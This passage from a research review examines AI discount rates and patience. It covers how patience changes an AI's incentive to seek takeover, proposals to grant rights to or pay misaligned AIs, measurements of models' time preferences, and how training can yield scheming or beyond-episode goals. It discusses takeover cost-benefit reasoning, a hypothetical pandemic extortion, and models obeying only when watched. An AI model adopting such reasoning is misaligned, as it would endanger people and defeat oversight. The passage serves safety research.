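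Suppose people produce 10 units per step as long as the AI leaves them half, but stop producing once it takes everything. The AI can then take 10 units once or 5 units at every step. It takes half if its discount factor γ is above 0.5. According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI or move to a rival, and the AI cares little about the future.

But this protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. Suppose the AI could give up income for ten steps to build machines that would then produce 6 units per step from the same resources, and that it could keep all 6 units. A moderately patient AI would still preserve the people, as it would preserve a fishery, but a very patient one, with γ above 0.982, would replace them.

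### Trade or takeover?

Matthew Barnett thinks lawful trade could be a better option than takeover for most AI systems, even those whose goals differ from people's. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. An AI that wanted paperclips could then work for money and buy them. If it had roughly human-level abilities, theft or violence would put its paperclips at risk, because people might imprison it or switch it off. Without such rights, it would have much less to lose.

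Rights would change a patient AI's choice more than an impatient one's. With a γ of 0.99, the agent that expected replacement after ten steps would bid for power at a 1 percent chance of success if winning multiplied its income by more than 9.6. With a γ of 0.9, the multiple would have to exceed 65. If the law guaranteed the agent's present income forever, the multiple would have to exceed 100, whatever its γ.

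The more patient an AI is, the less attractive lawful trade becomes compared with a takeover that takes a long time to prepare. Suppose an AI could go 100 steps without income for a 10 percent chance of multiplying its income a thousandfold. It would choose this over trading only if its discount factor γ were above 0.955.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that an AI with property rights would still want things that the law forbids. He imagines an AI whose human partners are managing a contract badly. It could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would gain 20 percent on average. Barnett had cited research that explains war as a failure of bargaining, but Byrnes objects that a bargain in this case would be extortion. The AI could demand money for not releasing the pandemic, then demand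 it again.

In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett answered that a pandemic would disrupt the economy and provoke retaliation while people still controlled much of the physical world. Later, people would be easier to harm but also less of an obstacle, so AI systems would have less reason to harm them. He added that today's AI systems will become obsolete, just as people grow old, and may therefore support rules that protect the weak. This last argument applies only to patient AI systems, since an AI that did not care about its later years would gain nothing from such rules.

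Byrnes doubts that the rules would hold. Most people follow social norms because they want to, so a society can usually rely on its police and judges. If almost everyone were selfish, the enforcers might break the rules too, or a large coalition might agree to replace them. Retaliation supports cooperation only if somebody remains able and willing to carry it out, so Barnett's proposal is most convincing while people, or AI systems that side with them, can still punish a takeover attempt.

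### Paying misaligned AIs

A more limited proposal is to pay a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, for specific help. Redwood Research suggests offering this to AI systems that have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI could reveal its real goals, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.

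Redwood expects most of the money to stay invested until society is stable and people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal. This arrangement suits AI systems that do not discount later rewards steeply, and it gives them a stake in a future that people control.

But patience can raise as well as lower the minimum share of income an AI would accept in return for not attempting a takeover. Suppose an attempt would give it a 1 percent chance of getting all the world's income forever and a 99 percent chance of getting nothing. People offer it a permanent share of that income if it doesn't try, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will keep their promise. If the payments and the gains from takeover start at the same time, it accepts any share above 2 percent, however patient it is. If they start at different times, the minimum share depends on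 its yearly discount rate, δ.

| When the income would start | δ = 1% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover now, payment in 50 years | 3.3% | more than all of it |
| Payment now, takeover in 50 years | 1.2% | 0.02% |

Patience reduces the payment needed to dissuade an AI from takeover if the payment would come later than the gains from takeover, and increases it if the payment would come earlier. If the AI would receive a single sum that it must spend at once, while takeover would bring it income forever, the payment needed is proportional to the AI's effective horizon. An AI with a horizon of 1,000 steps would therefore require 100 times as much as one with a horizon of ten.

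Redwood sees trust as the main obstacle. An AI cannot rely on the courts to enforce its contracts, and it may know that developers sometimes train models on invented facts. Larger offers can make up for some of its doubt, but implausibly large ones may increase that doubt. Redwood also expects that a powerful AI that always wanted more resources would ignore any offer, because it could expect to gain so much more from a takeover.

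### Risk aversion about resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to lower the price by changing how much an AI values additional resources, instead of how much it values the future. A risk-averse AI of this kind would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought's main example is an AI whose utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

1 − e^(−0.01w).

Wealth here includes the present value of future payments. Utility can never exceed 1, and $394 provides 0.98, so any further wealth can add at most 0.02.

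Suppose this AI has a 50 percent chance of a successful takeover and would end up with nothing if it failed. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay as promised, an offer of about $394 would be enough for it to cooperate. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe, even if it were certain that people would keep their promise.

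Under this proposal, a patient AI is cheaper to pay than an impatient one. A present value of $394 is equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day at a yearly discount rate (δ) of 10 percent, and about 1 cent a day at 1 percent. Patience makes the AI value the stream of wages more, but it cannot raise the utility of a takeover above 1.

Delaying the payment is also affordable. Forethought calculates that if the AI's δ were 10 percent, it would want $633 if it had to wait five years. For a 50-year wait, it would want about $46,000, or only about $650 if δ were 1 percent.

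Diminishing value also limits how much an agent will give up to gain influence. Suppose an AI values each step's income by the same formula and already has a secure income of $500 per step. Even unlimited income would raise its utility by only 0.7 percent, so it would go ten steps without income to gain the whole universe only if its γ were above 0.9993. An agent that valued income in proportion to its amount would go ten steps without income for a thousandfold increase with a γ of just over 0.5. If the AI's attempt had even a 1 percent chance of leaving it with nothing, no amount of patience would make the attempt worthwhile.

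Risk aversion deters an AI from attempting a takeover only if the AI has a secure income. An AI that expected to lose everything anyway would have little reason to avoid the risk, which is why Forethought combines risk aversion with payments to the AI.

A risk-averse AI could still care about the distant future, so designers would not have to give up the patience that long projects require. Forethought argues that it could also take risks for its employer if its pay rewarded them, as cautious hedge fund traders do when their bonuses reward risk. It would be reluctant to put its own money into risky investments, so it would struggle to grow rich enough to take control gradually.

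More risk aversion is not always safer. Forethought's example AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. A much more risk-averse AI would steal the $10 because that is more likely to succeed. Training could also have unexpected effects on an AI's character, and outsiders might offer it small payments of their own. Forethought suggests experiments to test what kinds of character the training produces.

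Payments can't deter an AI that is more confident of a successful takeover than of getting paid. A patient AI might reach that point by waiting for better odds. The agent whose chance of success started at 10 percent and rose by 1 percentage point per step would have an 80 percent chance after 70 steps. If it thought people were 80 percent likely to pay, no payment could prevent a takeover attempt after that. Forethought therefore recommends making deals earlier, while AI systems are less sure of success, and paying them for safety research that could help people align the more powerful systems that follow.

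## How patient are today's AI models?

Researchers have begun to measure how steeply language models discount later rewards, which affects what an AI would want in return for its cooperation. They mostly use a method psychologists developed for people. The model chooses between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and the researchers look for the later sum at which it switches to waiting. If it takes $100 today over $104 in a year but waits for $106, its yearly discount rate on money is about 5 percent.

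That rate is not the same as δ. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5 percent should wait for anything above $105, however impatient they are, because they can borrow against the later payment and spend the money today. A model's answers may therefore reflect what it knows about interest rates more than any time preference.

### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the discount weight for that delay was one half. They fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these weights, leaving out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the exponential curve matched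 them poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened.

The better fit of a hyperbolic curve is not evidence that larger models are more patient unless we also know their discount rates. Mazeika and colleagues infer that these models place considerable weight on future value because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays, but it can flatten out at a low value. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 per month gives money five years away less than 2 percent of its immediate value, while an exponential discounter that takes off 1 percent a month gives it 55 percent. The hyperbola overtakes the exponential only after about 54 years, and the experiment tested delays only up to five years.

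Two later studies estimate models' discount rates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question test. The discount rate (k) was 0.0016 per day for both Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and 0.0016 and 0.0025 for two small Qwen models, compared with about 0.013 for people. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The yearly discount rates that best fit their choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

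The table converts these results into the sum a year from now that would be worth $100 today.

| Test | Who chose | Sum in a year worth $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| 27 questions | People | $575 |
| 27 questions | Qwen3-4B | $191 |
| 27 questions | Claude, Gemini | $158 |
| Choosing for a user | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $112 |
| Choosing for a user | GPT-5 mini | $104 |

The models look more patient than people, but the two tests give different estimates of how patient the models are. Claude would want a premium of $58 for waiting a year in the first test and $5 to $12 in the second, depending on the version. The 27 questions probably overstate how impatient people are in ordinary life, since few people would turn down a safe investment that returned 400 percent a year.

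### How stable are the answers?

*EconEvals* provides the best evidence that the measured rates are more than noise. Newer models made more consistent choices, and adding a name for the user hardly changed them. Differences between models explained 98 percent of the variation in that check. But when the prompt specified the user's interest rate, anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the models chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time. The measured rate may therefore be only a model's guess about what a typical user would want.

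In other tests, models' choices were much less coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not reliably become more willing to wait as the later sum rose or the delay shortened. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models clustered at the patient end of the range, but several gave answers that implied a discount factor γ above 1, which would mean preferring $100 next year to $100 today.

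Rios-Sialer and colleagues got a different result with a finer version of their test. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the two Qwen models switched between the two sums. Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, above the human figure, and a k of 0.657 on one question. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

When asked to reason first, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money. That choice implies a discount rate k above 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times its rate on the standard test.

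Playing a role can also change a model's answers, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Heroin patients discount money about twice as steeply as other people. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user and to reason first, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, reasoning that waiting might help with impulse control. It was probably drawing on texts about addiction recovery.

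Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices substantially in the intended direction, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. The two models that followed the instruction also chose more patiently in the role of a finance minister and less patiently in a national disaster. If a one-line role can change a model's patience, a single discount rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave in a new setting.

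### Can models take account of a deadline?

An agent with a deadline should ignore rewards that arrive after it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this on 30 models by offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also included the date when the results would count. If that date was one to five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time.

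Only frontier models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the six-month payment 95 to 100 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. An older version of the same model chose the six-month payment 24 percent of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is under ten years. They cite the models' abrupt switch at ten years, but a model that reasoned correctly would also switch there, because the larger payment arrived after exactly ten years. Better evidence for their view is that some smaller Claude models' choices began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. Moving the larger payment to year seven would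 be a simple way to test whether the models follow the rule.

With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of patience. Growing from $20,000 to $100,000 in nine and a half years takes a return of about 18 percent a year, so an agent with any lower discount rate would wait. With a later payment of $500,000, it would wait at any rate below 40 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55 percent of the time, but its choices depended strongly on the order of the options. It chose the later payment 94 percent of the time when that option came second and 17 percent when it came first.

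### Time preference inside a small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choices. The model processes text through a stack of 36 layers. In one method, the researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. This method and three others all pointed to layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99 percent accuracy using the activity at layer 26.

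These layers are not specific to patience, since the researchers could also read from them, with about 95 percent accuracy, whether a chain of reasoning contained errors. The model represented time spans from seconds to centuries in order, but it still picked the first option when a deadline required it to use that information.

The team then tried to change the preference directly. They took the direction in the model's activity that separated long-term from short-term answers and added it while the model was running. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 77 percent. Subtracting the direction made short-term completions more likely. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 26, it had little effect on the model's writing, even though the preference was easiest to detect in the model's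 activity there.

Steering also changed the advice the model wrote. Asked how a team should handle a major challenge, it wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about deadlines and immediate steps when steered towards the short term. Stronger steering made its text incoherent. The evidence is limited to one small model's answers to 13 such prompts, which another AI model scored. The experiment also did not test whether the steered model would give something up for the long term, as opposed to writing about it.

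### Agents that can wait or act

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested how agents act in a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take 1 unit and stop, or keep waiting to receive 2 units at the end. The agent waited to the end in 82 percent of 84,540 runs, which covered eight mostly small or older models.

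An exponential discounter would wait if its γ were above 0.966, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 29 steps. But discounting cannot explain many of the failures. The larger reward gets closer at every step while the smaller one stays the same, so an agent that waits at the first step has even more reason to wait at the second. About 6 percent of agents took the smaller reward at the start, and another 11 percent took it after first choosing to wait, which looks more like inconsistency than impatience.

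Many of the agents also played roles. Of those that took the early reward, agents playing children mostly cited temptation, while agents playing old people mostly weighed costs and benefits. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 66. Without roles, almost every agent waited. The original experiment is famous, so the models may also have known which choice counts as self-control.

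Results were less orderly on a less familiar task, searching for a job. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), models accepted or rejected one wage offer at a time. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, jobs last forever and agents earn nothing while searching, an agent with a γ of 0.9 should accept any offer above 0.63, and one with a γ of 0.99 any offer above 0.87. No single discount factor explains an agent that accepts 0.5 and later rejects 0.7. Cook and colleagues could infer discount factors from the models' decisions, but found these choices less consistent, and the preferences behind them more fragile, than in simple games about sharing money.

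Exploring is closer to gathering influence, because an agent gives up reward now for information it can use later. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two partners to delegate work to. They usually settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one. This may be due to a lack of skill rather than impatience. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar habit in Google's Gemma 2 models, which did nearly as well as possible once they had enough information. In *EconEvals*, newer reasoning models explored more than older ones.

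Business simulations also make it hard to separate patience from skill. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), the company survived the full 132 months in only 16 percent of runs, but the failures may reflect poor financial skill rather than impatience. *CoffeeBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but told them to maximise their income over 90 simulated days. If they invested early, they may only have been following that instruction.

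### Does measured patience go with power-seeking?

Mazeika and colleagues separately measured models' attitudes to power. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then checked whether models preferred higher-scoring outcomes. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this did not change with size. Larger models were increasingly averse to coercive power, although some capable ones still favoured it. If the hyperbolic fit were a sign of patience, larger models would tend to be both more patient and more averse to coercive power. But size changes many things at once, and the study did not compare the two measures model by model.

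In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) looked at actions instead. They put frontier models in charge of a simulated computer system and watched for self-preservation, acquisition of unneeded resources, growing autonomy, changes to the environment and concealment. Corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent per model. When prompts explicitly told models to seek power, the test detected power-seeking every time. The study did not measure time preference, so a low rate could mean that the models were impatient, had no use for power, or objected to taking it.

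Questions about money cannot distinguish between these explanations. A financial adviser may recommend a forty-year pension plan to a client without wanting to own the fund. A model that chooses $106 next year for a user is in a similar position, and even when the money is supposedly its own, it has no way to spend it. Slama, Souly and colleagues point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that models cannot strategically pursue misaligned goals unless their preferences influence what they do. This leaves open whether training gives models lasting goals of their own.

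A more informative experiment would let an agent either earn reward now or first gather tools or permissions that raised its later reward. If it gathered for ten steps to double its reward, but not to raise it by 10 percent, its γ would be between 0.933 and 0.991, provided that the task had no known end and the agent understood the odds. Researchers could then steer the same model towards the short or the long term and count how often it took permissions it had no right to. Because power-seeking is rare, reliably detecting a rise in that rate from 2 to 4 percent would take about 1,100 runs in each condition.

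## Does training on short tasks produce agents with short horizons?

Developers can't tell from measurements of today's models how patient the next ones will be, and they can't reliably set a model's horizon through the length of its training tasks. Training affects a model's goals only through the behaviour they produce, and goals with very different horizons can produce the same behaviour in a short task. A model trained on ten-minute tasks may therefore care about more than the next ten minutes.

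### Three horizons

An agent's reward span is the time over which training adds up its reward. Its planning span is how far ahead it can predict the results of its actions, and its goal span is how far ahead it cares about them. For example, a gardener who is paid by the day can plan a border that takes three years to fill out, and may care how the garden looks in thirty years.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains why the period over which a model is rewarded does not determine the period its goals cover. If developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, a model that wants coins only within those ten minutes may collect as many as one that wants as many coins as possible over all time, and the two would then get the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have favoured concern for what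 happens in a trillion years, although some people do care about that.

A goal span can also be shorter than the reward span. For example, a model's goal might be for each of its answers to be honest, with no concern for what follows from them.

Developers can misjudge the reward span too. Carlsmith separates the "intuitive episode", which is what developers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which an action's results can affect training. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, but it may be much longer than developers think. For example, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but their training also favours processing that helps with later tokens. Treating each token as a separate episode would therefore underestimate the length of the incentivized episode.

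### How language-model agents get their reward

In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. According to Redwood Research, the standard practice for language models is to give a single reward at the end of the episode, for example when code passes its tests. Every action's return then equals that reward. This requires a discount factor γ of 1, so the standard method does not discount within an episode.

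A lower γ would make the early part of a long task hard to learn. If each token is a step and γ is 0.999, the first token of a 10,000-token attempt gets about 1/22,000 as much credit as the last. If γ is 0.99, the first token gets practically none.

Training therefore gives full weight to everything up to the end of the episode and none to anything later, as an agent with a deadline would. With γ at 1, the reward span also grows automatically as developers move to longer tasks. People usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, which can overstate the reward span. An agent that does a day's human work in an hour has a reward span of about an hour, unless a slow test or a human reviewer delays the reward.

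Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a single conversation or task. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is its own episode, and if they reward the joint result of many conversations, all of those conversations belong to one episode.

The model may not measure time as its developers do. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish every job within 100 clicks and keystrokes, which could take minutes or weeks depending on how quickly its user replies. He thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it has some limit in calendar time.

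### How a goal could outlast the episode

A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode on which the agent was trained or scored. Carlsmith describes three ways a model could acquire one.

The model might acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode before it understands how developers are training it. While it doesn't know that other episodes exist, "get coins" and "get coins in this episode" lead to the same actions. Once it does know, it may conclude that it will get the most coins by scoring well now, so that training doesn't change its goal, and escaping human control later. Carlsmith calls this strategy of performing well in training to gain power later "scheming".

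A model that already understands its training could also develop such a goal for unrelated reasons. For example, a scientific assistant's curiosity might grow into a wish to understand as much of the universe as possible.

Finally, training might lengthen a goal because the longer version scores better. A model that indulges its curiosity during a task will lose reward. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity far into the future, it would have a reason to do the task well now, to protect that curiosity from further training. However, training makes small adjustments that each improve the score, and Carlsmith doubts that these would produce such a long-term goal. A slightly longer-lasting curiosity gives the model no reason to scheme if it still cannot escape in that time. He compares this with trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far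 future by slightly altering a few connections in his brain.

The main reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals do not usually come with a time limit. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether somebody solves it afterwards. This argument is plausible for goals about results in the world, but less so for goals about how the model behaves, such as giving honest answers.

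A goal that extends beyond the episode may still have too short a horizon to matter, as with the model that cared about six months of coins but could not escape for a year. Carlsmith finds the arguments that a model would care equally about all future times fairly weak, though people who write about scheming sometimes assume it would.

### Why training might remove such a goal

Events after the episode cannot affect the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about them. Training also penalises such concern whenever it lowers the reward. For example, the maths model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century.

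This pressure grows with how often the model can trade reward now for results later. If a model gives up a tenth of its reward at every such chance, but the chance arises in only one episode in a thousand, its average reward falls by 0.01 percent, and training might never correct the habit. If developers create the chance in half of all episodes, the loss is 5 percent. Carlsmith recommends offering such trades deliberately and training the model to refuse them. He expects this to work best before the model understands its training. Afterwards, a model that wanted coins over all time might refuse the trade to protect its goal, and it would look the same as a model that cared only about the present episode.

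Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers train a model with standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, and the resulting model is somewhat more capable than people, has coherent goals and understands its situation. He thought shorter tasks might reduce the risk.

### Longer tasks and long-term judgements

Training on month-long episodes would not reward a model for caring about the following year, so the case against beyond-episode goals also applies to long tasks. Carlsmith still thinks long tasks make these goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would get used to reasoning about distant results and learn to predict them better, and a long-term goal could build on those habits and skills. He also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year would more readily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care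 about the next five minutes, but says he cannot justify this.

Developers cannot always wait for the outcome they want a model to achieve. A company that wants a model to raise its profits over the next year cannot run thousands of year-long episodes, but it can reward actions that reviewers expect to raise profits. If this works, the model will have a long-term goal that extends well beyond its short training episodes. However, the model might instead learn only to impress the reviewers.

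Carlsmith thinks these judgements could also instil the wrong long-term goal. Reviewers may recognise that a plan would make the company successful in three years without seeing that it would harm other people. They would then give the same reward to a model that cared about the harm and one that did not, whereas rewards based on the actual results could differ between the two.

Ordinary safety training already involves long-term concerns. A conversation may last only a few minutes, but Carlsmith points out that developers want the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. A model that did not care what happened after the conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse, unless it objected to giving such help regardless of the consequences.

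### Which motivations does training select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, argues that a motivation gains influence over a model if the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen that motivation. A model can score very well because it simply wants reward, because it has a long-term goal and seeks reward in order to survive training, or because it has a collection of narrow habits that suit its training tasks.

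Because these models get the same scores, other factors determine which one training produces. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours long-term goals. But a model that wants reward for its own sake doesn't have to work out why reward is useful, so it can act with less reasoning. Redwood Research adds that a rule such as "seek reward only while it serves my goal" never changes what the model does in training, so the rule might gradually disappear. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, acknowledges that the account leaves out how AI systems might change their goals by reflecting on them.

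A model might also want reward beyond its own episode. Anders and Alex argue in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) that the text models first learn from often treats an AI as a single individual with one name. A model may therefore start out seeking reward for every copy of itself, and this tendency could survive if later training does little to discourage it.

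Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give more weight to that early learning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, a model may care about outcomes roughly as far in the future as such a character would, even if all its training tasks are short.

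Researchers have begun to test whether models aim to satisfy the grader that scores them in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user, preferred a different style. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's preferences. This gap tended to grow during a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

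Training seems to make some models more sensitive to what earns reward. But the method does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect a longer-term goal, so it does not measure how far ahead a model's goals extend.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) started with a model that already had the long-term goal of helping all users as much as possible over time. They then trained it in the usual way, rewarding it at the end of each task for good work and for following company rules, some of which conflicted with that goal. The reward did not remove the goal's influence. After training, the model's obedience depended much more than before on whether it was being observed. It was observed during every training task, so always obeying would have earned no more reward than obeying only when watched.

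A comparison model without the implanted traits did not develop the same strategic behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding short tasks can fail to remove a long-term goal, but it does not show that doing so creates one. Long-term goals could also appear after training. Redwood Research suggests that one might arise during use, either by chance or because someone gives the AI a very ambitious task, and could then spread to other copies through shared memory.

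### Selection among learners

Even a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for cheating now | Reward for cooperating now |
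|---|---|---|
| Cheated | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the next one by a full unit, so it is worthwhile for an agent with a γ above 0.5. An agent with a γ of 0 should always cheat. In ordinary training with γ set to 0, the agents almost always learned to cheat.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. They used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. Each learner still updated itself with a γ of 0, yet agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large, especially if the intervals were short.

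This happened because a learner's reward on the step that counts depends on what it did on the step before. A learner that usually cooperates gets 0 on that step, while one that usually cheats gets −0.5. A cooperator that suddenly cheats gets 0.5, but falls behind if it cheats again. Selection between learners therefore favours giving up reward now for more reward later, even though each learner's own training doesn't take the later reward into account.

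Krueger and colleagues also found that some agents learned to cooperate without any selection between learners. These agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. With a γ of 0, agents cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The agents tended to repeat their previous action, so they mostly saw the rewards for cooperating twice (0) and cheating twice (−0.5), which made cooperation look better for the current step than it was. This happened only under particular starting conditions, and without them the agents always learned to cheat. Where cooperation took hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

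As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that a different learner benefited from each sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, though it stayed as high as 20 percent with 10 learners and selection after every step.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where 20 recommendation programs tried to predict which articles users would choose. Selection between the programs made their predictions more accurate, but it also made the users and their interests change faster. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60 percent accurate, so weak systems may pass a test for this problem that stronger ones would fail.

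Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a policy with one adjustable number, so it could hardly have had goals about the future. The agents acquired a habit that had the same effect as patience. Developers of language models also test several versions and deploy the one they prefer, and this selection could favour similar habits. Carlsmith cautions that it may be much weaker than the pressure from training.

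### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Hubinger and Xu's *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes how an agent is trained from how it thinks. In myopic training, an action is reinforced only by its immediate reward or rating. A myopic thinker gives up nothing now for the sake of later results. Myopic training may or may not produce a myopic thinker, and Hubinger and Xu acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what myopic thinking is.

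Hubinger and Xu illustrate the difficulty with a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and takes away 10 in the next episode. An agent with a γ above 0.1 per episode would not press it. They want agents that reliably press it, because an agent that leaves it alone is giving up reward now for the sake of reward later, as a model that deceives its trainers does.

But an agent that cares only about the present episode might also leave the button alone. It may reason that its predecessor thought the same way it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 units. If it doesn't press, its predecessor probably didn't either, and it gets 0. It would then act like a patient agent even though it gives no weight to the next episode.

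Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, and an agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that step 1,000 has passed, it expects to lose more than the 1 unit it would gain by pressing. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in real use might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

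An agent might also suspect that an earlier version of itself is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and could then give up reward to serve that version's goals. A short horizon does not make a goal safe either, since an agent that cares only about the present could still want nothing except to leave the button alone.

Hubinger and Xu suggest designing agents that ignore such reasoning. An agent that considers only what its action causes would press the button in the first example, because its action cannot change what its predecessor did. However, agents that consider more than what their actions cause sometimes earn more, so the first kind of agent might rewrite itself to become the second. One commenter on the essay expected that ensuring agents reasoned in this restricted way would be about as hard as aligning them.

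## Can designers limit an agent's horizon, and what does it cost?

Designers can choose which later results count towards an agent's reward by lowering the discount factor γ, setting a deadline, dividing the work into separate episodes, or having an overseer judge each step. However, short training tasks do not guarantee short-term goals. Same-length preferences and risk aversion weaken the incentive to seek influence without shortening the horizon. Steering changes a model's time preference after training.

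### Discounting, deadlines and resets

A lower γ and a deadline can give an agent the same effective horizon but lead to different choices. Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward per step. It can forgo this for a while to work on a project that yields a one-time reward, then go back to receiving 1 unit per step. A γ of 0.9 and a deadline ten steps away both give future rewards a total weight of 10.

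| Steps without income | Smallest payment accepted, γ = 0.9 | Smallest payment accepted, ten-step deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 13 | 8 |
| 20 | 72 | none is enough |
| 50 | 1,930 | none is enough |

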